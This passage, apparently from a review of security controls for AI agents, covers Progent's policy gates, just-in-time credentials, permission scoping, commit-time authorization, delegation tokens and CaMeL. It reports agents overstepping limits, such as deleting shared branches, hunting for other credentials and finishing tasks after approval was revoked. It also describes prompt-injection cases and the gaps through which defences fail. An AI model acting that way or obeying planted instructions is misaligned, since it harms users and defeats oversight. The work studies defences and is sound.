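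The checks are short programs that can be written for very different fields. In tests with a simulated household robot, rules stopped all the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. For an agent that writes and runs code, rules intercepted over 90 per cent of risky programs, but the researchers had consulted descriptions of the same risks when writing those rules. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87 per cent of the rest. In all these tests the user had asked for the risky action, so the tests did not measure how well rules stop attacks by outsiders or overreach by the agent.

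AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches and allows everything else. This makes it easy to add to an existing agent, but it protects only against problems the rule writers foresaw. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec as a comparison, with a small set of rules against deleting files, uploading data and touching system files. The paper studied other kinds of failure, including agents that rewrote their own goal or did extra work that looked consistent with the task, and these failures may not involve deleting or uploading anything.

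### How Progent decides on a call

Progent has the opposite default and blocks any call its policy does not allow. A policy *P* is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as a number being below a limit or an address matching a pattern. When the agent proposes a call *c*, the gate checks the policy's rules in a fixed order.

1. It selects the rules for the tool that *c* names.
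2. It tries the forbid rules. If the conditions of one are met, it blocks the call.
3. It tries the allow rules. If the conditions of one are met, it runs the call unchanged.
4. If nothing has matched, it blocks the call.

No model takes part in this check, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. After a block, the gate can end the run, consult the user, or return an error message, which is the default for Shi and colleagues. Their message includes the reason for the block and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments" and finish the task. That is sensible advice for an agent misled by planted text, but it invites an overeager agent, which was already working on the user's task, to look for a way around the block.

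Writing such a policy by hand for every request would take longer than many of the tasks themselves. In Progent, a language model drafts it from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can revise the policy after each tool call. It first decides whether the call could require a change, without seeing the result, so that text planted there can't influence the decision. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that a change could be needed.

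The new proposal is still open to manipulation, because the model has now read material that an attacker may control. Progent therefore checks what the proposal would do. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* lets through:

*A*(*P*) = {*c* : *P*(*c*) = *c*}.

The gate accepts a proposed policy *P′* automatically if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Shi and colleagues call this a narrowing, a term that includes leaving the policy as it is. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. A proposal that withdrew ten permissions and added one would still be an expansion, because it allows a call that the old policy blocked.

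Progent tests the condition with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical constraints. Software can't list every possible call, because the body of a message can be any text. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P′* would allow and *P* would block. If none exist for any tool, the proposal is a narrowing.

As a result, between one approval and the next, the sets of allowed calls form a chain that can only shrink or stay the same:

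*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls every word the drafting model reads after the start. It does not ensure that the first policy is good, and it does not prevent an approver from accepting the wrong expansion.

### An example from P₁ to P₅

In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The email, with the subject "TODOs for the week", turns out to ask the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace messaging service.

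| Policy | What the agent has just learned | Change to the policy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | The user's request | Allows a search for emails from Alice with that subject | First policy, drafted from the request |
| *P*₂ | Alice's to-do list | Adds reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Needed: expansion |
| *P*₃ | The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allows Slack messages only to "alice" | Not needed: narrowing |
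| *P*₄ | Recent emails, one with a planted order to forward the inbox to an attacker | None | Not needed, unless the model proposes to allow sending email |
| *P*₅ | The gate has blocked an attempt to forward the inbox | None | Not needed |

*P*₂ allowed the agent to send a Slack message to anyone. The solver finds no message that *P*₃ would allow and *P*₂ would not, so the change to *P*₃ takes effect immediately. Going back to *P*₂ would need approval, because it allows a message to Bob, which *P*₃ blocks.

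At *P*₄ the drafting model may recognize the planted order as a trick and leave the policy unchanged. If it is fooled, it proposes adding the tool that sends email. The solver identifies this as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. In this example, the agent still obeys the planted order and tries to email the inbox. No rule allows that tool, so the gate blocks the call. The agent then posts its summary to Slack as the user asked, which *P*₅ allows.

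The approver's job is harder than it looks from the table. The request to read emails and write to Slack came from the text of an email, and so did the request to forward the inbox. The solver treats both as expansions, so the approver can tell them apart only by knowing what the user wants.

### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of attacks. The first, AgentDojo, simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which the agent comes across planted instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that drafts policies, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On the second, Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of work, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those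 of legitimate ones.

When nobody attacked the agent, Progent slightly reduced the share of tasks it completed, from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent, according to figures that Singh and Srinivasa cite for AgentDojo. Under attack, Progent raised the share from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent, since an agent that can't carry out the attacker's order is more likely to return to its task.

Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0 per cent attack success rate with Progent set to approve every expansion, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore never stopped anything, so the result does not test monotonic confinement. The protection came from the default block and from the drafting model's judgement about which tools a task required. The first policy provided most of this protection, since attacks succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time with no later changes. When Progent refused every expansion, the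 rate was slightly lower than with automatic approval.

No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, but the reviewer was assumed to be careful and to reject any expansion that added an attacker's address.

Only 6 per cent of policy changes were expansions, the only kind a human approver would have to judge. This is encouraging, because people who face constant requests tend to stop reading them. But the number of requests also depends on how often the policy changes. AgentDojo's tasks are short and fairly well defined, and a coding agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs another tool, folder or server would probably ask more often.

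Models newer than GPT-4o resist planted instructions better on their own. When Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent of the time with it.

AgentDojo and ASB test attacks by outsiders, not overreach that the agent initiates itself. The attacker tries to get the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as paying a stranger, which a policy based on the task will rarely allow. When an agent overreaches on its own, the action is closely related to the task. It may use the same tool the task requires, with arguments that differ only slightly from acceptable ones.

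Progent would probably stop some of this. If a user asks which emails she could delete, a sensible initial policy would let the agent read emails but not delete them, and Progent would block any attempt to delete one. Progent is less likely to help with the request to "clean up old branches". The model that drafts the policy works from the same vague request as the agent, so it may make the same mistake and permit deleting branches from the server, which Progent would then reliably allow. Shi and colleagues list ambiguous requests among Progent's limitations for this reason. A person who reviewed the initial policy could catch the error, and would at least be reading a specific permission to delete shared branches instead of a vague instruction.

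### What a rule about arguments leaves out

A tool call contains a name and some arguments, but much of what makes an action acceptable is not in the call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to "clean up old records" and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard that matches every record. A rule can forbid wildcards or limit the number of deletions. But the arguments don't show whether the user wanted these particular records deleted, so a rule strict enough to block the mistake will also block a user who does want them deleted.

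A survey by Zheng and colleagues gives an idea of how common this problem is. They took 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and sorted them by what a gate would need to enforce each one.

| What enforcement requires | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one kind of variable declaration to another |
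| A record of earlier events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

Only the 29 per cent in the top row suit a gate that checks one action at a time, and checking even those often requires more information. "Never modify upstream source code" applies to a single file, but somebody has to specify which files came from upstream. Of the rules that software could in principle check, 74 per cent depended on such facts about the project or the current task.

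Rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions are also hard to enforce. "Run the tests before committing" means after the latest edit, so a gate has to record when the agent last changed the code, when it last ran the tests, and whether they passed. ActPlane keeps such a record. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit evaluated each call separately and could not yet detect a series of permitted calls that together do something forbidden. This gap matters more when the agent is good at planning.

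Even when the arguments contain everything relevant, whoever writes the rule must anticipate the form it will take. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only four exact versions of a harmless message to leave the sandbox. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate messages because the agent had written the line break as two characters where the rule expected one. A more tolerant version let the legitimate messages through and still blocked the attacks. It worked because the agent could properly send only one message, which is rarely true of email.

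### Why a shell weakens the rules

Progent's example works because its tool for sending Slack messages is narrow. The tool takes the recipient and the text as separate arguments, so a rule about the recipient covers every message it can send. Coding agents, however, do most of their work through a shell, which runs typed commands, or an interpreter for a language such as Python, and each of these tools takes a program as its only argument.

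Enforcing a rule on a shell call requires inferring what the program will do from its text. AgentSpec's rules for code search for text that indicates an action, such as a call that runs the `rm` command to delete a file. An agent can bypass them unintentionally, for instance by using Python's own function for deleting files. Wang, Poskitt and Sun acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate, and regard the text search as an initial safeguard.

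For the same reason, blocking by default gives less protection once the policy allows a shell. A rule that allows `python` allows anything Python can do, and a rule that allows the project's test command allows whatever the agent has written into the tests. The gate then checks every tool call but not every access, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces this to a mismatch between policies, which people state in terms of the task, and the tools agents act through, which range from simple commands to full interpreters.

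The operator can replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that takes a local branch's name and deletes that branch. Rules about arguments then become useful again, but the operator has to build a tool for each job, and the agent can do only those jobs. This may be acceptable for a company's refunds agent, but few programmers would accept it for a coding agent.

The alternative is to keep the shell and rely on the operating system to enforce the rules. Singh and Srinivasa included cases in which a file path was an alias for a protected file. The gate compared only the path's text with its list, so it let the agent change the file. The sandbox checked where the path led and blocked the change. Claude Code has a mode that relies on its sandbox in this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode runs commands without asking the user if they can run inside the sandbox. Other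 commands, such as those that need a server not on the approved list, go through the ordinary permission rules.

Sandboxing works well for files and less well for anything on a server. A sandbox can keep the agent out of folders it shouldn't access, whichever program it uses. But to upload its work, the agent needs a connection to the code server, and a script that deletes shared branches uses the same connection. Only the server can reliably distinguish an upload from a deletion, and what it permits depends on the agent's credential. That credential can be limited to a single step and expire soon afterward.

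## Granting permissions only when a step needs them

Most credentials allow far more than the task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where many teams keep their code. A user who signs in with an older type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, but it keeps the other tools and its access to the other repositories the whole time.

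A just-in-time grant is a narrow permission that an issuer gives the agent when a step needs it and withdraws soon after. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this with `sudo`, the Unix command that gives a user greater powers for one task. The paper notes that such fine-grained control is still uncommon in agents.

### One grant from request to expiry

In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) built a system of this type for agents that manage cloud servers. In their example, an agent has to open a firewall port for a new service.

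1. Identity. The agent proves which agent it is. Its identity lets it inspect the servers and submit proposals, but not change anything.
2. Request. The agent proposes one operation on one resource, in this case opening port 443 on a named firewall group to a range of internal addresses.
3. Check. An admission service outside the agent compares the proposal with the company's firewall policy. If the proposal passes, the service signs a certificate containing the exact operation, its target and details, an expiry time and a single-use number.
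4. Issue. Just before the change, a program called the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used or revoked it, and that the servers are still in the state the admission service saw. If someone has since shut down that part of the network, the broker refuses. Otherwise it obtains a temporary credential from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, for that type of change to that firewall group.
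5. Use. The broker makes the change itself, so the agent never holds the credential.
6. Withdrawal. The broker logs the outcome and the credential expires.

AWS cannot always restrict a credential to a particular port, so a proxy checks the port and addresses against the certificate before forwarding the request. The change takes a fraction of a second, but the shortest credential the broker can get from AWS for this purpose lasts 900 seconds (15 minutes). For the rest of that time, safety depends on how little the credential allows and on keeping it away from the agent.

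The broker added about 137 milliseconds to a typical firewall change, most of it spent checking the current state of the servers. This delay hardly matters for a firewall, but He and Yu consider the method too slow for systems that make adjustments every few microseconds. They also sent the broker several types of bad requests, 1,000 of each, including reused certificates and requests that differed from what the admission service had approved. The broker rejected them all. This shows that the checks work as designed, but the broker can't check whether an approved change is a good idea, so it will carry out a mistake if the admission service certifies one.

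### An identity that cannot act

An agent needs some credential before it can request one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox and resolves it by separating the credential that identifies the agent from the authority to act.

The agent needs an identity credential before it makes its first request, and the credential usually lasts from one request to the next. If it also allowed deleting branches on the server, the agent would have a standing permission to delete them. Even if the issuer refused a request to delete a branch, the agent could use its identity credential to make the call directly.

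An agent may also search for other credentials, as one did in the case from Anthropic's incident log. The search will find nothing useful if the agent's own identity has no permissions and it can reach no other key. Parkinson and colleagues consider the most demanding assumption in their proposal to be that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, including routes that use credentials stored inside its tools. He and Yu likewise require the cloud service to reject changes from anyone except the broker and separate emergency accounts. Adding just-in-time grants achieves very little if the old keys remain in place.

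### Counting record-minutes

Suppose a customer support agent works for four hours with access to a database of 50,000 customer records. One way to measure its exposure is to multiply the number of records by the minutes for which the agent can reach them:

50,000 records × 240 minutes = 12,000,000 record-minutes.

Now suppose that the agent handles three requests in that time, and each requires one record for two minutes. With a separate grant for each,

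3 grants × 1 record × 2 minutes = 6 record-minutes.

The exposure is two million times smaller. If the agent misreads an instruction at another point in the shift, it can't misuse customer records because it has no access to them.

Parkinson and colleagues use a similar measure, authority-time, which gives more weight to more powerful permissions. Record-minutes don't weight permissions, so reading a record counts the same as deleting it, and a postal address counts the same as a medical history. Record-minutes also don't show whether the agent had the right three records.

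Counting record-minutes is misleading mainly because it treats breadth and time as interchangeable. A grant covering all 50,000 records for ten seconds comes to about 8,300 record-minutes, a reduction of more than 99.9 per cent, but a script might copy every record in that time. For software this fast, the largest number of records within reach at any moment is a better guide to the worst case. In the example, one-record grants reduce that number from 50,000 to one, provided they do not overlap.

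### Predicting what a task needs

The figure of six record-minutes holds only if the issuer knows which three records the agent needs. Companies rarely set employees' permissions that precisely. They usually grant everything a role might require, because adjusting access for each task would take too much administration. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can try to predict from it which permissions the agent will need.

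Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if three checks allow it:

- a role ceiling, which lists everything an agent in a given department may ever have;
- a task classifier, a model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs;
- a set of forbidden combinations, such as reading the company database and sending web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both.

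The test tasks come from an earlier paper by Noyan, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. It contains 600 office tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the fewest permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. The labels agreed closely with a human review of 60 tasks. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks, tested it on the other 100, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only six examples.

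| Error on the 100 test tasks | Small trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one permission too many | 23% | 42% |
| At least one needed permission missing | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 per cent of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, had to average at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. In practice, an agent would have to ask for more access in a fifth of its tasks, or fail them.

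Noyan also measured how much of the "attack surface" each check removed, weighting permissions by risk and using an agent with all 15 as the baseline. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9 per cent, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent. The measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. At the setting that produced 84.4 per cent, 23 per cent of the test tasks lacked a permission they needed. Such errors cannot explain the whole rise from 27.9 to 84.4 per cent, which suggests that most of what a role permits is unnecessary for any one task.

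The rule against forbidden combinations removed no further permissions, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rule reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent and left the other three unchanged. It also blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in the three affected departments. Almost none of the blocked tasks needed both permissions in the pair, but the department's ceiling contained both, so the rule removed one before the work began. Noyan suggests applying the rule while the agent works and blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first, but nobody has tested this.

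All the test tasks were legitimate, and no agent carried them out, so the error rates don't measure how much overreach or how many attacks the system would prevent. The test tasks also came from the same six departments as the training tasks, so the system could make more errors on tasks from a new department.

According to Noyan, the classifier doesn't need to improve as agents do, because it reads the user's request and never judges the agent's work. This is an advantage, and it also prevents the agent from influencing the classifier to get broader permissions partway through a task. But anyone who can alter the task description can still mislead the classifier, and a stronger agent can do more with the permissions it receives. A quarter of the classifier's excess grants were for permission to read the database, which covered both harmless and sensitive data. A better classifier can't fix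 that, because the permission itself is too broad.

### Showing the agent what access costs

Noyan's system sets the agent's permissions from outside and gives it no information about them. Parkinson and colleagues propose also giving the agent information about how much access each possible step would require, so that it can choose a step that requires less. They cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

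Elastic least privilege is a scheme in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can request more within an envelope set by its owner, but it can never exceed a ceiling that forbids certain combinations. In one example, the ceiling prevents a single session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. Each extra permission is a lease that lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding a lease draws down a budget that slowly refills. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every permission above the baseline.

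The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ,

where the sum covers every extra permission that the agent holds. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of the combination already present. With one of the three elements, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

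In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so *s* is 1.5 and the charge for reading the code is 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write would add a second element, raising *s* to 3, and the charge for reading and writing together would be 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that takes these charges into account reads for six minutes to find the fault, requests write access for another six, and then gives up both permissions. Its total charge is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. If it held both permissions for 20 minutes from the start, the total would be 240.

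The budget also limits authority-time, which over any period cannot exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra the owner approves. In the example, with a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the limit for an hour is 900 units, equivalent to reading fifteen repositories for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues caution that this limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

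In their simulated attack, planted text contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing what it has read.

No real agent has used this system. The simulation follows a script, with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible. The limit on authority-time follows mathematically if the issuer controls every route, labels such as "sensitive" are correct, and credentials expire on time. It is not yet known whether agents would respond to the prices. They might ignore them, or save so much that they fail the task. The proposed experiment would compare agents that have no prices, an instruction to prefer less access, prices alone, or prices with an enforced budget. A high price can also reveal that a resource is sensitive,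 and it would be worth learning what agents do with that information.

### Checking again when the effect occurs

An agent may read an approval, prepare, and act later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes an agent that prepares a software release but loses its only approval before publishing. The files have not changed, so a version check passes and the service still publishes the release. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check applies here too.

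Commit-time authorization moves the decisive check to the moment an effect becomes permanent. At least one complete and current justification must then cover exactly that effect. A justification includes an approval that is still in force, the facts that approval relied on, any steps that had to come first, and a match between the approved action and the one about to happen. The service must check all this in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. Otherwise, somebody could revoke the approval after the check but before the change.

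The word "complete" rules out a subtle error. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force but applies to the wrong version. The second applies to the right version but is no longer in force. Software that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although no valid approval exists. If *J* stands for a justification and *k* for a condition, the safe rule is

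∃*J* ∀*k*: *J* satisfies *k*,

meaning that one justification satisfies every condition. The faulty rule is

∀*k* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *k*,

which lets a different justification satisfy each condition.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories about approval failures that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved running a script, but its contents changed before it ran. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is across products.

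Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost authority. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task without authority.

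| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

In many of the runs counted in the first column, the agent had no way to discover the change, so that column doesn't measure disobedience. The last column depends more on the agents' own behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Notices worked well when they arrived in time. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it had sent the change before the notice could reach it.

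A service that checks approval at the last moment doesn't depend on the agent noticing that the approval has been revoked. In another test, agents running in OpenHands fixed bugs and tried to publish the results after someone had silently revoked their approval. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 unauthorised releases, and the code passed its tests every time. A second service that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of the 12 runs with that second service, the agent then published to a test area for which it had separate approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had named the test area as the fallback, so this doesn't show what an agent would do if it had to find its own alternative.

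### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent may divide a task among other agents, each of which needs some authority. If the main agent passes on its own credential, a sub-agent that only has to summarise documents can also edit them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent pass on only the part of its authority that the smaller task requires. The framework, from Google DeepMind, remains untested.

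*AGENTCAP* (2026) turns this into a condition that software can check. A token permits an action *a* on a resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e*, and a number *d* that limits further delegation. A token for a sub-agent, marked with a prime, is valid only if

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

The sub-agent can therefore do only what the main agent could do, and only while the main agent could still do it. Because *d* falls with each hand-over, the chain must eventually end. Progent applies a similar rule when it accepts a narrower policy without asking anyone.

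The condition compares each sub-agent only with the agent above it, so on its own it would let an agent with five calls left create ten sub-agents with five calls each. To prevent that, the issuer has to count all the sub-agents' calls against one shared limit. Parkinson and colleagues propose this for their budget. They also apply the ceiling to everything the group has read, so that one sub-agent can't read private data and have another publish it.

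In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), who work for a company that sells security software for agents, built a broker that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-over and ties it to the identity of the agent receiving it. In 2,000 simulated hand-overs, a sub-agent under an attacker's control could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it received the main agent's credential. The reduction follows almost directly from the design, because the tokens listed only the actions in each small task. The simulation did not test whether a real agent would divide the work that neatly. A thief who stole both a token and the sub-agent's identity could still use the token, so even an identity that grants no permissions by itself needs protection.

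Developers can't assume that their tools limit delegated authority. Dantuluri and Sundi found no such limits built into three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. MCP's authorization rules gave partial protection but did not require authority to shrink at each handover.

### Where short grants fall short

A brief permission can still allow more than its step needs. If permission to write to the code server covers both uploading and deleting, an agent given two minutes of access to upload its work could also delete every old branch. A setting on the server, or a proxy like the one that checks He and Yu's firewall ports, has to allow uploading without also allowing deleting.

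Revocation also takes time. The broker built by He and Yu checks a central service for revocations every five seconds, and in their tests the delay averaged 2.6 seconds and reached 5.2. An agent can make several calls in that time. Refusing new credentials also doesn't cancel one that AWS has already issued. Santos-Grueiro's system has a similar gap when the approval and the resource belong to different services. The approval service then issues a single-use reservation, which stays valid until it expires even if the owner withdraws the approval. Shorter lifetimes narrow the gap but cause legitimate work to fail. In one test with sixteen simultaneous workers, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit.

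Withdrawing a permission quickly does not undo what the agent has already done with it. An email stays sent, and a customer record that the agent has read remains in its context. An agent with brief permission to change a system could also create something that remains after the permission ends, such as a scheduled job or a new access key. For data, Parkinson and colleagues suggest labels that persist after the permission ends. With these labels, a session that had read both private data and untrusted input could not write to a public place until the harness had discarded its whole context. This would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner made an exception.

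Small grants can add up to a large one. If the support agent made 50,000 separate requests, each for one record for two minutes, every request might pass its own check. The total would be 100,000 record-minutes, less than 1 per cent of the figure for standing access, but the agent would have read the entire database. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. Single-use tokens do not solve this problem. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that an issuer can supply a fresh token for an authorization that the agent has already used, so the system must count uses of the authorization itself. That prevents the agent from using one approval twice, but guarding against 50,000 different approvals requires a limit on total access for a task or a day.

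The issuer also needs a reason to grant each request, and the easiest source is the agent's own explanation. An issuer that relies on this explanation in effect lets the agent set its own permissions. An overeager agent can get a bad request approved without lying, since it may judge that deleting the shared branches is part of the job and give a sensible explanation. Referring the request to a person helps only if that person has better information and still reads the requests carefully.

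Parkinson and colleagues would therefore build the explanation from facts the issuer itself holds, such as the user's task, the access requested and the kinds of data the session has handled. For the support agent, the issuer could look up the open ticket and grant access only to the record of the customer who opened it. If a coding agent finds halfway through a repair that it needs another repository, there is no such ticket to check. The reason for the request is in the agent's plan, and an issuer that can't examine the plan must either decide without knowing the reason or rely on the agent's own account of it.

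## Fixing or checking the plan before the agent acts

A harness can make the agent state its plan before running any tool. Whoever grants permissions then knows in advance what each request is for, and can approve the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step as it comes up.

### What a plan must contain

Someone who approves each step as it comes up has the latest information. When the agent proposes to delete a branch, for example, it has already listed the branches, so the approver can check the name. But some harm comes from a combination of steps. As Odersky, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent might read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with permission for both. Someone who approves the whole plan in advance can connect the two steps, but has to decide before anyone knows what the agent will find.

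A plan such as "find the old branches and tidy up" is too vague to check. For the branch request, a checkable plan would specify:

- Tools: list the local branches, read their dates, and delete a local branch, in that order.
- Targets: merged local branches older than three months. Nobody knows their names yet, so the plan gives a rule for choosing them.
- Data flows: every name that reaches the deletion tool comes from the list of local branches.
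- Stopping point: report the deleted names and end the run.

The harness must also enforce the approved plan. Otherwise, the agent can still take actions outside it.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, solves this by making the plan a program and running only that program. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) as a defence against planted instructions. It has three parts, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe before extending them:

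- A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read what the tools return.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs from it. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each call.

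Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the team's general channel and tell him about a meeting. Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-line program that would do this.

1. `messages = read_channel_messages("general")`. The interpreter stores the messages and labels them as untrusted.
2. `email = query_ai_assistant(...)`. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because anyone who can post in the channel could have influenced it.
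3. `send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")`. Before sending, the interpreter checks both arguments. The planning model wrote the text, but the recipient came from the channel.

If an attacker posts an order to forward the whole channel to a stranger, it has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the only model that reads the order can't call tools. The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob, which would change one of the program's values but not its steps. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the message to that address, but it would also block the message if the address were really Bob's.

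The difference from an ordinary agent can be written in two lines. Let *u* be the user's request, *t* the tool descriptions and *d*₁, *d*₂, … the results that the tools return. An ordinary agent's model *M* chooses each call *c* after reading all the results so far:

*c*ₙ₊₁ = *M*(*u*, *t*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ).

In CaMeL, the planning model *P* writes the program *π* before there are any results:

*π* = *P*(*u*, *t*).

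The results are inputs to *π* but never to *P*. They can determine which branch of an "if" the interpreter follows, but they can't add a step that the planning model did not write. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

Control-flow integrity still leaves an attacker some influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans often include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and have the planned click open the attacker's site.

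### Security and lost work

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks used to test Progent. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Progent completed 59 of them in the same comparison, though at least 20 attacks got past it.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 harmless tasks, and it completed 49. CaMeL's policies blocked another 26 although there was no attacker, and in the remaining 22 the program did not do what the user wanted. The gap between 29 and 49 suggests that the model, the policies and the adaptation to the test strongly affect the result, so neither figure is a general measure of how much usefulness an agent loses under CaMeL.

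CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a main agent had to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. All three agents ran CaMeL. An attacker had planted an order in the database. The main agent included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

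Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels for passing on work, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data channel. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

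| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
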